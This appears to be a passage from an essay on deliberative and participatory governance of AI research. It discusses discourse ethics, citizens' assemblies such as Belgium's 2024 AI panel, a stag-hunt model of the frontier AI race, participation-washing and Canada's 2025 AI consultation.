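The participants then have to ask the pragmatic question of whether the software could work. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence and found that people express the same emotion in different ways, and that the same facial movement can express different emotions. A scowl may mean anger or only concentration. More data might make the software more accurate, particularly data about the person's situation, but a face alone seems to be poor evidence of what someone feels.

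This finding also affects the moral argument, because a norm that might be acceptable for an accurate instrument could be unacceptable for one that often misclassifies calm people as angry.

#### Exchanging reasons

Each group can now offer reasons, and the others can say whether they could accept them.

| Who speaks | Reason offered | Could the others accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Carers of people with dementia | Software could alert a nurse to distress that a patient cannot describe | Probably, if it works and somebody can consent for the patient |
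| Employers | Staff will be friendlier if software watches their faces | Hardly, since the staff bear the cost and can't easily refuse |
| Job applicants | A misread face could cost them a job, and they could not prove the mistake | Yes, since most people have to apply for jobs |
| People with facial paralysis | The software will misread them more often than others | Yes, since nobody would want to be in that position |
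| Researchers | Nobody can predict what basic research will be good for | In part, though it does not justify every use of the results |

The carers and the job applicants can both be right, so the participants would probably revise the norm. They might agree that a state may fund research on distress in patients, using recordings of volunteers, if the researchers test it on people with unusual expressions and the law forbids employers to use the results on their staff. The job applicants could still refuse, because once researchers publish a model, someone abroad may adapt it for job interviews despite the ministry's promises.

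But their refusal also needs a reason. Under (U), people compare a norm with the alternatives, and not funding the research also has consequences, since some patients will go on suffering unnoticed. If each side has an objection that the other cannot answer, neither norm passes the test, and they cannot reach a decision using (U).

#### What remains for a vote

Even if the participants agreed completely that the research is morally permissible, they might still disagree about whether it deserves €20 million that could pay for more nurses. They would also face the ethical question of whether they want to live in a society that uses machines to try to read people's feelings, even for kind purposes. Reasonable people will differ on both questions, and a legislature can settle them by voting. It can also vote while the moral objection is unresolved, because the decision cannot be postponed forever.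 The job applicants would then have to obey the result, but losing the vote would give them no reason to think their objection had been refuted.

### Deliberating about opaque systems

An equal right to speak does little for people who cannot find out about the subject under discussion. Participants in the emotion-recognition debate could at least look up how faces and feelings are related, but even the developers of many AI systems cannot fully explain why a system produced a particular output.

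In *Towards a deliberative framework for responsible innovation in artificial intelligence*, Buhmann and Fieseler (2021) start from the conditions of a good discussion and ask how opacity interferes with each. Two of the principles they explain in a summary published by the Norwegian university NTNU are that every voice should have the chance to be heard, within reasonable limits, and that participants should get help to understand the basic mechanisms of the system under discussion. The second goes beyond Habermas's rules, which give people the right to question any claim but do not oblige anyone to teach them enough to do so.

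Buhmann and Fieseler divide the work among several groups. BI Norwegian Business School's *Killer robots, surveillance and lost jobs*, another short account of the same research, says developers should be open about the shortcomings of their technology. Journalists explain technical matters to everyone else, while activists and other civil society groups press for accountability and publicise failures. Citizens don't have to understand neural networks themselves, as long as they can rely on people who do and who have no stake in the product.

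The proposal depends heavily on good journalism and on companies' willingness to disclose failures that could hurt their sales. It is also aimed mainly at AI in use, where activists can point to people a system has harmed. A research plan has not yet harmed anyone, and outsiders seldom know it exists. Buhmann and Fieseler's later paper, *Deep Learning Meets Deep Democracy*, comes closer to addressing the research agenda because it calls for debate about the goals of AI as well as the means. It treats the industry's expertise as one contribution to a wider system of public discussion, which is a sensible way to use that expertise without letting the experts decide alone.

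#### Later proposals

Fourie (2025), in *Deciding How to Respond*, proposes that policymakers go through three "spaces". In the first they agree on rules and procedures, in the second people contest what an AI system means for society, and in the third someone makes a decision and answers for it. Fourie thinks regulators concentrate too much on risk and should also ask whether a system would expand people's freedom, meaning what they are able to do and what opportunities they have. That question would suit a debate about research, because people can discuss which benefits they want before there is a product to regulate. The third space also gives the discussion an end point, which discourse ethics lacks. But the framework is a guide for officials, who could still decide against the people they had heard.

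Other researchers want to use AI to help larger groups deliberate. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, describes a system in which language models sort thousands of contributions and draft a joint statement. Each clause would link to the comments it is based on, and the draft would have to state any unresolved conflicts. Participants could challenge a clause that misrepresents them, and people would have to ratify the final text. Everyone would get at least three challenges per round, and people whose views are rare in the discussion would get more. Zaghouani suggests 3 + 2(1 − p) challenges per person, where p is the share of contributions from that person's group, so members of a group with a 10% share would get 4.8, or about five. Nobody has yet tested the design with real participants.

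The French political philosopher Bernard Reber is sceptical of most existing tools. In *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2025), he calls them an "engineers' democracy" that produces improved surveys. People type a short opinion, and software groups it with similar ones, but nobody has to answer anyone else. Reber wants designers to settle on democratic principles first and then judge the software by them. His complaint is fair from the standpoint of discourse ethics, which gives less weight to a person's opinion than to the reasons she can offer when somebody objects.

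### Agreement and steering

The most common objection to discourse ethics is that people rarely reach a consensus. They still disagree about AI after years of debate, and on a strict reading of (D) one stubborn participant could invalidate any norm. Political scientists such as William Riker go further and regard the common good as an illusion.

Habermas had a partial answer. (D) requires only that people could agree for good reasons, so someone who refuses without giving any has no veto. For laws, he also accepted compromises and majority votes. But somebody has to judge which refusals are reasonable, and if the majority judges, it may simply dismiss the minority's reasons. It seems better to use (D) to find unanswered objections than to make it a condition that every decision must meet.

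Habermas thought that people who argue seriously are trying to reach agreement, and he called reaching understanding the "inherent telos", or built-in purpose, of speech. But he wanted only the force of the better argument to move them, and an organiser who needs a joint statement by a deadline adds another kind of pressure. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, raises this concern about an AI mediator that Google DeepMind named after Habermas and trained to write statements that a group will endorse. On Volpe's reading, as Zaghouani reports it, Habermas did not hold that organisers should structure deliberation towards consensus. People have to assume that agreement is possible in principle, or there would be little point in giving reasons, but they may still disagree at the end. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, likewise objects that the tool gives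 humans a secondary role in the process.

### People who cannot take part

A decision to build larger models now may affect people born in 2080, who cannot object. The rules of argument also admit only people who can speak and act, which excludes patients with advanced dementia even from debates about emotion-recognition software meant to help them.

Habermas allowed participants to speak for the absent by imagining their point of view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, in the extreme case, two people could hold a discussion on behalf of everyone alive and everyone yet to be born, which is barely different from Kant's thinker reasoning alone. A practical remedy is to appoint an advocate to argue for the absent, as Wales has done with its commissioner for future generations since 2016. Several advocates would be better than one because they can correct each other, as relatives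 and nurses do when they disagree about what a patient wants. But no advocate can know what people in 2080 will care about, so claims about their consent deserve less confidence than claims about the consent of people who can be asked.

### Unequal speakers

The American political theorist Iris Marion Young supported public discussion but thought its usual rules favour some people over others. In *Communication and the Other* (1996), she argued that deliberation tends to reward speech that is assertive, orderly and unemotional, a style that educated middle-class men are more likely to have learned. She wanted greeting, rhetoric and storytelling to count as well. For example, a call-centre worker who describes what it is like to smile at a camera all day can teach listeners who have never had such a job something a policy paper would not, even if she offers no general argument.

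Lynn Sanders made a harsher case in *Against Deliberation* (1997), drawing on studies of American juries in which men and people with higher-status jobs talked more and had more influence. She argued that some citizens are less practised at presenting arguments, and that others will be ignored however good their arguments are. Sanders proposed starting with testimony, in which people tell their own story without having to look for common ground.

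A defender of Habermas can answer Young fairly easily, because his rules explicitly let people express attitudes, desires and needs, and a story can do that. Sanders's point is harder to answer, because a right to speak does not make others listen. Organisers can limit speaking time, let disadvantaged groups meet separately first and train facilitators to bring in quiet participants. These measures probably help, but they cannot remove a prejudice that listeners are unaware of. Himmelreich's warning that better-off people will dominate participation therefore applies to the discussion itself as well as to who attends.

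### Companies that argue strategically

Habermas distinguished communicative action, in which people try to reach agreement through reasons, from strategic action, in which they try to influence others to get what they want. A company that sends a lobbyist to a public hearing usually acts strategically. Buhmann and Fieseler concede in their NTNU summary that self-interest, power imbalances and superior information make businesses unlikely to solve AI's challenges through deliberation.

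Apel saw that good intentions would not be enough. In Benhabib and Dallmayr's collection, he describes two politicians negotiating disarmament who both sincerely accept discourse ethics. Each is responsible for a country and cannot be sure the other will keep to the rules, so disarming on trust would be irresponsible. The chief executive of an AI company who sincerely wants everyone to slow down faces a similar problem with competitors.

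People may not act on what they are convinced is right, even when they have no competitors. Habermas (1998) acknowledged that once morality loses its religious basis, knowing what is right no longer guarantees the motivation to do it. That is one reason he thought modern societies need law, which people can obey out of conviction or merely to avoid a penalty.

Public argument can still put some pressure on insincere speakers, an effect Elster called the civilising force of hypocrisy. A company can't tell a hearing that it opposes a rule because the rule would cost it money, so it has to appeal to safety, jobs or national security, and its critics can then hold it to what it said. If it claims that only competition from its rivals keeps it from slowing down, legislators can propose a law that binds every company, and it will need another reason if it still objects.

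## Citizens' assemblies

Few people take part in the kind of argument Habermas described. Legislators work to a timetable, lobbyists have interests to protect, and most citizens have jobs and families. A citizens' assembly is meant to give a small number of people better conditions for such argument. The organisers choose members by lottery (sortition), usually pay them, and give them several days for the work.

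### The case for choosing by lot

In *When the People Speak* (2009), the American political scientist James Fishkin argues that people have little reason to study public questions, because one vote or survey answer changes almost nothing. Many answers to ordinary polls are therefore first impressions, and some respondents make up an opinion on the spot. But if a random sample of the public studied and discussed a question, in his view, its answers would show what the whole public would think if everyone did the same.

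In the late 1990s, eight Texas electricity companies held deliberations with their customers. On average, the share of participants willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%, and Texas later invested heavily in wind power. This is close to setting a research agenda, since the companies asked customers what to build.

Fishkin's argument is about what informed people would want, and they could still be wrong. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, argues in *Democratic Reason* (2013) that a diverse group can also find better answers than a group of the most able individuals. She draws on a model by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which anyone working on a problem eventually gets stuck because she can't think of a change that would improve her solution. Able people with similar training tend to get stuck at the same point, but someone with different experience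 may see an improvement that they missed. For example, engineers might be satisfied with software that fills every hospital appointment, until a bus driver points out that it gives patients from the villages appointments before the first bus arrives.

For numerical estimates, Page gives an exact formula:

squared error of the group's average = average squared error of its members − average squared distance of their guesses from the group's average

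Suppose new software will eliminate 20 jobs at a warehouse, and two people predict 10 and 26. Their average prediction is 18, so the group's squared error is 4. Their individual squared errors are 100 and 36, which average 68. Each prediction is 8 away from the group's average, so the average squared distance from it is 64. Subtracting 64 from 68 gives the group's squared error of 4. If both had predicted 10, the group's squared error would have been 100.

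Diversity helps here because the two people made opposite mistakes, but it would not help if everyone had the same misconception about AI. The Hong-Page model also assumes that members recognise an improvement, but people choosing between better coding assistants and software for people with slurred speech may disagree about what counts as better. The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the Hong-Page theorem is trivial once its assumptions are spelled out. Landemore's argument seems strongest when an assembly is searching for overlooked problems. Fishkin's argument is more useful for choosing priorities, and the kind of assembly he has in mind would be a practical way to find out what Kitcher's informed citizens want.

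### The Danish consensus conferences

Lay panels entered science policy in Denmark. In the 1970s, the US National Institutes of Health began holding consensus conferences, where medical experts assessed new treatments. The Danish Board of Technology, which advised the country's parliament, borrowed the format but replaced the expert panel with ordinary citizens. Its first conference, in 1987, was about gene technology in industry and agriculture.

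A typical panel had about 14 members. The board selected them from volunteers for a mixture of ages, occupations and education, so the selection was not yet a true lottery. The members spent two weekends studying the subject, wrote their own questions and had a say in which experts to invite. At a public conference lasting three or four days, they questioned the experts and wrote a report, in which the experts could correct only factual mistakes.

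Richard Sclove, an American advocate of such conferences, reported in *Town Meetings on Technology* (1996) that they influenced the Danish parliament to exclude genetically modified animals from its first biotechnology research programme. If so, lay people helped decide which research the state would not pursue. It surely helped that the board worked for parliament and that the programme was still under discussion. The state stopped funding the board after 2011, and the board continued as a foundation.

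### From the question to the reply

Assemblies today are usually larger, with 40 to 150 members or more, and recruit by lottery. Most follow roughly the same steps, and somebody could bias the result at each step.

1. A commissioning body, usually a government, frames the question, and it can exclude an answer in advance. In 2023 the European Commission asked 150 randomly selected EU citizens what should guide the development of "desirable and fair virtual worlds". Petit and Oleart (2026), in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, object that this wording left no room to ask whether the EU should develop them at all.
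2. The organisers invite thousands of people at random and hold a second lottery among those who accept, balancing the group by age, sex, region and education. People who distrust the government or can't get time off are less likely to accept. If the organisers don't also balance attitudes, the group may contain too many AI enthusiasts.
3. Members learn about the subject from briefings, talks and demonstrations. Whoever selects the material can make one side look stronger. At the virtual worlds panel, the organisers showed a promotional video by the carmaker Renault without any critical view to set against it.
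4. Members question experts, whom the organisers usually choose. Answers can also come too late. In the first session on virtual worlds, experts replied only on the last afternoon, after members had begun work on their recommendations, and a theatre group gave comic answers to the same questions.
5. Members deliberate in small groups with a facilitator, who can cut off an awkward question or hurry a group towards agreement.
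6. Members draft recommendations, often from facilitators' notes. Whoever merges thirty ideas into ten decides which ones disappear.
7. Members vote. Organisers set the threshold, and DemocracyNext's *AI governance*, by a group that promotes assemblies, favours a supermajority. If members have to vote on several proposals at once, they may accept one they dislike to save the others.
8. The commissioning body replies. Ideally it explains what it will do about each recommendation, but it can accept the convenient ones and ignore the rest. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass on the proposals of France's climate convention unfiltered. In 2020 he rejected three of the 149, and his government later weakened many others.

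### Deliberative polls

Fishkin's own format, the deliberative poll, measures changes in opinion. Participants answer the same questionnaire before and after deliberating, and researchers compare the two sets of answers, ideally also with those of a control group that did not take part. Participants do not have to write or agree on anything together, so they are under less pressure to conform. But they can only answer questions that someone else has written, which was also a problem with Arnstein's playground surveys. Members of an assembly can recommend something nobody asked about, though confident speakers and good writers may have more influence on the text.

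Taiwan combined the two formats to deal with fraudulent advertisements that used AI-generated likenesses of famous people. According to *Cyber Ambassador Taiwan*, the website of Audrey Tang, then digital minister, organisers sent 200,000 text messages and chose 447 volunteers by lottery. They deliberated in 44 online rooms, and software summarised their proposals the same day. About 85% agreed on three measures, including making platforms liable for some of the losses, and a law followed. Tang's account describes the ministry's own project, and the participants discussed how advertisers and platforms behave, not research.

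### Belgium's citizens' panel of 2024

In the first half of 2024, when Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the EU, its foreign ministry chose AI as the topic for a national citizens' panel. The ministry hoped the panel would inspire the EU's strategic agenda for 2024 to 2029.

The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU (2024) described the recruitment of members in the panel's report, *A Citizens’ View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU*. The organisers sent letters to 16,200 random addresses and drew 60 members from the 1,170 people, about 7%, who volunteered. They sent half of the letters to people in less favourable circumstances, because poorer people are less likely to volunteer, and set aside about a third of the places for people aged 16 to 24. They paid each member €320 and provided childcare, as well as hotel rooms for those who lived far away. Even so, 47% of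 the members had some higher education, against a target of 41%, and only two had no more than primary schooling. Three people dropped out.

The panel met over three weekends between February and April. On the first, members tried out 15 uses of AI, in fields such as health, defence and the media, and put questions to experts. On the second, they discussed in small groups what would be desirable or undesirable in areas such as work, climate and education. On the third, experts commented on the drafts, and the members finished the text and voted on it. They approved all nine of its key messages almost unanimously.

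Missions Publiques, one of the firms that ran the panel, explains in *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence* that the members produced a vision of what they wanted from AI instead of a list of recommendations, because the organisers feared that technical advice would soon be out of date. Their concern was reasonable, but a vision makes it harder to check whether a government has done what the members asked.

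#### What the members wanted

Some of the messages were specific all the same:

- On research, the members wanted more money for universities and research centres, computing infrastructure for small companies, and investment in niches where Europe already had a lead. They were especially hopeful about nuclear fusion and medicine.
- They proposed assessing uses of AI against various criteria and fining suppliers that failed, to discourage useless applications. A system that saved lives could justify a large environmental footprint.
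- They thought the EU's AI Act was wrong to treat deepfakes as a low risk.
- They preferred several European AI companies to a single champion, and suggested taxing profits made with AI.
- They asked for global agreements on ethics, climate and social justice, with willing countries going first, as some had done with landmines.

The panel mostly asked for more research, as the EU's expert group had done. The proposal on useless applications came closest to identifying work that developers should not do. One member objected that making polluters pay would mainly punish research and development. The members also admitted that they had not fully developed a view of AI's effects on the economy, and proposed a separate panel on them.

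By the end, the participants were much less worried about AI. Their average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5, and their agreement that it threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5. Their trust in Belgian and European institutions hardly changed.

Learning could explain these changes, but the choice of speakers may also have contributed. Petit and Oleart, who attended all three weekends, report that most of the more than 40 experts came from research, consulting and business, and none from trade unions or critical digital rights groups. The organisers thought the members had been too negative early on, and changed the line-up for the last weekend to compensate. When one member remarked that talks on military AI often mentioned Ukraine but not Israel's use of AI against Palestinians, a moderator interrupted and moved on. Petit and Oleart openly criticise such panels and could follow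 only the French-speaking groups, but the organisers themselves gave the reason for changing the speakers.

#### The official response

The members presented their work on May 25, 2024, at a ceremony where the Belgian government, EU institutions, companies and civil society groups responded. Dubravka Šuica, a vice-president of the European Commission, praised the members and hoped that politicians would learn to trust citizens more, according to a European Commission speech. According to a text about the panel on the Brussels Press Club website, there was a gap between the members' concerns and the AI Act, especially over deepfakes and the environment.

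The panel came too late to close that gap, because EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, more than two months before the panel's first weekend. The strategic agenda was still open, and when EU leaders adopted it in June 2024, they included AI among the technologies in which Europe should build its own capacity. The panel had wanted this, but EU leaders had wanted it before the panel met, so the agenda is not good evidence that the panel influenced them.

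Later panels on AI have worked differently. In French-speaking Switzerland, 40 citizens produced 20 proposals in November 2025, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). A citizens' jury in the German state of Baden-Württemberg dealt specifically with AI research.

### Proposals for a global assembly

The Belgian members realised that European rules would not stop other powers from developing AI as they liked. Advocates of sortition have therefore proposed assemblies that draw members from around the world. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) called for a global assembly alongside local ones. In *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) hoped that a permanent assembly, then being set up with an initial focus on climate,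 would later take on AI.

By August 2026 Landemore thought there might not be time to begin with assemblies. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposed three stages. First, the big AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it, and language models would turn the answers into a draft within months. People would then discuss the draft with one another online. Finally, national and local assemblies would feed into a global one, which could ratify, amend or replace the text.

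The result would be a kind of constitution for AI, though no court could enforce it. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gained influence over decades. She concedes that chatbot users do not represent humanity and that the models are not neutral. *The Economist* compared 25 models with surveys from 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's. The companies would also have a conflict of interest, since they would be running a consultation about who should control them.

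The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign with a more modest aim, to bring community assemblies and global citizen deliberation into international AI governance. Its main focus is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations forum that began in Geneva in July 2026. Connected by Data, the British group behind the public panel mentioned earlier, is the campaign's interim secretariat. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) covered several possible designs, including a network of local discussions with a common framework and a body that would commission work from existing assemblies. The campaign has sent the UN recommendations for the next Dialogue, and in September 2026 it was developing a toolkit for community assemblies. The Dialogue lets governments and others talk but cannot pass binding rules, so even if the UN adopted the Citizens' Track in full, citizens would gain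 influence only over the forum's discussions.

Neither proposal would put an assembly in charge during an emergency. The blog post *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* (2026) argues that this is right, because when an AI system malfunctions, specialists have to diagnose the fault and officials have to respond quickly. An assembly could decide beforehand how much risk is acceptable and what officials may do in an emergency, and could judge afterwards whether they acted properly.

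### The stag-hunt argument

On September 23, 2026, Landemore and Tang proposed in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that an assembly with time to deliberate could also decide how fast frontier AI should advance. Eleven days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower progress, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk had quickly agreed. Landemore and Tang think the companies still cannot slow down by agreement, because the US and Chinese governments each fear giving the other an advantage.

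They compare the races between companies and between countries to a stag hunt, a situation in game theory named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays in position, but any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. They would all rather share the stag, and a hunter leaves only if he expects the others to leave. Here the stag represents a pace slow enough to make AI safe, and the hare represents a temporary lead.

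Some invented numbers show why trust matters. Suppose company A has one rival and values the possible outcomes as follows:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 4 | 0 |
| A races | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the probability that the rival slows down. On average, slowing down is worth 4p to A, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Slowing down is better if 4p > p + 2, or p > 2/3. Now suppose inspectors would catch a cheating rival early enough for A to catch up, so that slowing down alone is worth 1 instead of 0. Then slowing down is better if p > 1/2. Verification makes cooperation easier without punishing anyone, which is why Landemore and Tang think rivals need assurance more than coercion.

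The conclusion changes if A would most like to race while its rival slows down. If the 3 in the table becomes a 5, racing is worth 3p + 2, which is more than 4p even if A is certain that its rival will slow down. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust cannot solve it, so somebody has to penalise racing or make cooperation more rewarding.

#### Does it fit the race?

Landemore and Tang's description depends on the belief that a temporary lead is worth less than a shared slowdown, because uncontrolled AI might ruin the leader too. The chief executives' statements suggest that they believe this, but are weak evidence. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that even in a stag hunt, a player who intends to defect may gain by persuading the others to cooperate. In the table, a company that races gets 3 if its rival slows down and 2 if it doesn't, so a company has a reason to call for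 restraint whatever it plans to do.

President Trump seems to value a lead more highly. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". If he means it, the American government is in a prisoner's dilemma, whatever the companies want. Since most American adults think AI is moving too fast, voters' preferences may be closer to the hunters' than the president's are.

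The number of players also matters. If a company has five rivals and each independently has a 90% chance of slowing down, the chance that all five do so is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, which is below the two-thirds that company A needed in the first example. A real slowdown might survive one small company's defection, but a large group of rivals still needs more assurance than a pair.

The stag hunt probably describes some companies better than it describes the US government, and the Chinese government's preferences are harder to judge from outside. Preferences could also change, since a serious accident might make a government value a lead less and a military breakthrough might make it value one more.

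#### Could an assembly provide the assurance?

Landemore and Tang think assurance requires verification and a witness that every side finds credible. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. But the companies hire the evaluators and set the risk thresholds, so a rival government has little reason to trust the results. Landemore and Tang therefore want an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both companies and governments.

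An assembly's members could not do the verification themselves, because they could not know whether a secret training run was under way in a data centre unless inspectors had access to it. Inspectors generally need the consent of the government concerned. *Who's Driving?* (2025), which models competition between countries and private laboratories, draws on the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections for this purpose. Such inspections could provide assurance on their own, but an assembly could provide very little without them.

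An assembly could still help rivals that want to slow down by proposing a limit. Each rival will suspect the other of proposing the limit that suits it best, so a limit from a neutral body would give them something to agree on. The assembly could also hear the inspectors in public and say whether each side had kept to the limit. An accusation from randomly chosen people with no stake in the race would be harder to dismiss than one from a competitor.

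Both depend on the rivals accepting the assembly as neutral. If seats were proportional to population, about 17% of the members would come from China and 4% from the United States. Americans might object to those shares and doubt that the Chinese members could speak freely.

An assembly without powers would also need someone else to act on its findings. In her August essay, Landemore suggests that countries that refuse to take part could lose access to joint safety research and preferential chip supplies. That might work against a small country, but American companies design most of the advanced chips, so other countries could hardly use chip supplies to pressure Washington. The other sanction, public shame, works slowly. The Universal Declaration had decades to gain influence, while AI companies release new models every few months.

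The assembly might not choose a slowdown, and supporters of a slowdown would have to accept that if people everywhere are to set the pace. The Belgian members asked for global agreements, but they also wanted AI development in Europe to remain rapid and warned that such agreements could slow Europe down to the advantage of other powers. Their organisers had repeatedly told them that Europe was lagging behind, so a differently designed panel might have decided otherwise.

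## Critics of invited participation

Critics of invited participation argue that whoever invites the public also sets the question and can ignore the answer. They would not be surprised that the Belgian panel's organisers changed the speakers partway through. At worst, they argue, the result is participation-washing, a show of involvement without any power. In their view, people influence AI by organising themselves and putting pressure on those in charge through unions, campaigns, lawsuits and refusals to cooperate.

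### Mouffe on conflict

Much of the theory behind this view comes from the Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe. In *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism* (2000), she agrees with Habermas that democracy is more than adding up preferences, but rejects his hopes for consensus. Her reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Habermas knew that real discussions fall short of his ideal. He put this down to practical limits, such as people's inability to set their own interests aside completely.
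2. Mouffe thinks the obstacle lies in politics itself. Every settlement favours some people and rules out what others wanted, so no consensus can include everyone.
3. An announcement that everybody agrees therefore hides who lost, and makes it harder for them to reopen the matter.
4. People also enter politics as members of groups, with passions as well as arguments. A theory that recognises only arguments misses much of what moves them.

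Mouffe calls her alternative agonistic pluralism, after the Greek word for a contest. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) explains that agonistic pluralism aims to turn enemies into adversaries, who share democratic principles but disagree about what these require. A screenwriter and a studio that wants to replace her with software have opposing interests, which a weekend of briefings on AI would not remove. Mouffe would want the two sides to fight openly, under rules that let the loser try again.

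Defenders of deliberation reply that this leaves no way to tell a just outcome from a mere victory. If the studio wins because it has more money, Mouffe needs a standard for calling the result unfair. She can appeal to principles that adversaries share, such as equality, but then people have to argue about what equality requires, and Habermas designed his rules for such arguments.

### Work, consultation and justice

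Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warned AI researchers against participation-washing at a time when many of them were trying to involve the public. They distinguish three forms of participation:

- In participation as work, people improve AI systems, often without knowing it or receiving any pay. ImageNet, a collection that helped launch modern image recognition, consists of millions of pictures that hundreds of thousands of people took and online pieceworkers labelled.
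- In participation as consultation, designers ask a group for its views during a short project and then leave. Where cities require workshops before they approve a building, the workshops can become a performance.
- In participation as justice, designers and communities work together for years, to the benefit of both.

*Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) describes the last of these as letting communities help decide "if and how a model should be built". Whether to build a model at all is a decision about the research agenda, and most consultations leave it out.

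Sloane and colleagues doubt that companies can achieve participation as justice, because their profits depend on scale. If a proper partnership cost $50,000 per town, a company selling its software to 1,000 towns would have to spend $50 million on partnerships, while copying the software would cost it almost nothing. Sloane and colleagues recommend at least asking people for consent, letting them opt out and paying them for their work. They also propose a public database of failed participation projects.

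The same methods can have different results depending on who has power. In the 1970s, Scandinavian workers, often backed by strong unions, helped design the technology they would use in their jobs. Large American corporations adopted similar methods for office technology. According to *Power to the People?*, the corporations' products improved, but the people who helped design them gained little. The difference was probably due more to the unions than to the design methods.

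### Pressure without an invitation

Organised groups have won several disputes about AI. In 2019, tenants in a Brooklyn housing complex stopped their landlord from installing facial recognition at the entrance, one of the examples that Sloane and colleagues give. In 2020, a Dutch court ended the government's use of SyRI, software that searched personal data for signs of welfare fraud, after civil liberties groups and a trade union federation sued. American screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that bars studios from making them use AI.

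All three disputes were about how people use AI. A 2018 protest at Google was closer to a dispute about the research agenda. About 4,000 employees signed a petition against Project Maven, in which Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI. The company let the contract expire and made the weapons pledge that it later dropped.

In each case the protesters could block or withhold something the other side needed. The landlord needed a state agency's approval, the Dutch government had to obey its courts, and the studios and Google needed their staff. Customers who boycott a chatbot use the same kind of pressure, but a company can replace a subscriber more easily than an experienced engineer.

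### Telling participation-washing from shared power

The critics' arguments suggest some questions to ask about any consultation, panel or forum:

- Can participants change the question?
- Can they say no to a project, or only comment on how to carry it out?
- Who chooses the participants, and do the people most affected have the time and money to take part?
- Can outsiders check the official summary against what participants said?
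- Do the organisers record what they changed because of the participants, and why they rejected the rest?
- What can participants do if the organisers ignore them? They might have a vote, a right to sue or work they can withhold.
- Does the relationship continue after the announcement?

*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a ledger that would answer some of these questions by recording who took part and whether their input changed anything. It concedes that organisations might focus on filling in the fields, so it also calls for independent oversight. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that the institution still decides whose participation counts, however refined the records become, and that more precise categories filter out whatever does not fit them. This is a good reason to give the most weight to what participants can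 do when the organisers ignore them, such as voting or striking, since neither requires the institution to recognise their views first.

### Canada's 30-day sprint

Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act drew criticism for a lack of consultation, and the bill died when Parliament was prorogued in early 2025. That September, Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, announced a "national sprint" to prepare a new strategy. The sprint consisted of a task force of experts and a public consultation, mainly an online survey, from October 1 to 31.

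#### The task force

The Canadian technology news site BetaKit reports in *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* that the task force has 26 members, but the innovation ministry (ISED) names 28 in its official list, *AI Strategy Task Force*. The lower figure may come from an earlier list, because the government added at least one member later. Scassa writes in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that the government appointed a Black law student after a large group of Black scholars complained that nobody on the task force came from Canada's Black communities.

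Eleven of the 28 members held posts at companies, banks or investment firms. One worked for a trade union, the Canadian Union of Public Employees, and none came from a civil liberties or human rights organisation. Three of the four members who covered research and talent were professors of computer science.

#### The survey and the boycott

The survey had 26 questions. The first question about research was "How does Canada retain and grow its AI research edge?", and the next asked how to coordinate universities, industry, government and defence to accelerate research. Respondents could name promising fields or write that Canada should slow down, but no question asked whether it should slow down or which research it should not pursue.

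At the end of October, civil society groups and academics published an open letter, *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy* (2025). They wanted the government to extend the deadline to February 2, 2026, make the task force more representative and rewrite the survey. They refused to take part until it did, calling the consultation "a facade for manufacturing consent". More than 100 people and organisations signed at first, and 275 had signed by March. The government did not extend the public's deadline. Scassa points out that the experts' reports, originally due within about a month, did not appear until February.

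More than 11,300 people and organisations responded to Canada's survey anyway, or about 270 per million inhabitants, compared with 19 per million in Australia's 2023 consultation. Filling in a survey takes less effort than writing a submission, so the comparison makes Canada's public engagement look stronger than it was. The respondents were also not a representative sample of the population. Of the 1,860 who named their sector, 35% worked in information technology or cybersecurity.

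#### A summary written with language models

The ministry (ISED) published its summary, *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy*, in February 2026. Four language models, from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had sorted 64,600 answers into themes, and some of their output went directly into the text. Staff reviewed the work at several stages and reported that the system sorted at least 90% of responses correctly, so up to about 6,500 could be in the wrong category. The summary omits the models' instructions and the number of people who held each opinion.

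The chief AI officer of Cohere, a Toronto company, sat on the task force. Cohere's model helped sort the public's answers, and the finished strategy presents the company as a national success. This does not show that Cohere influenced the summary, but a government trying to win the public's trust could easily have chosen a different model.

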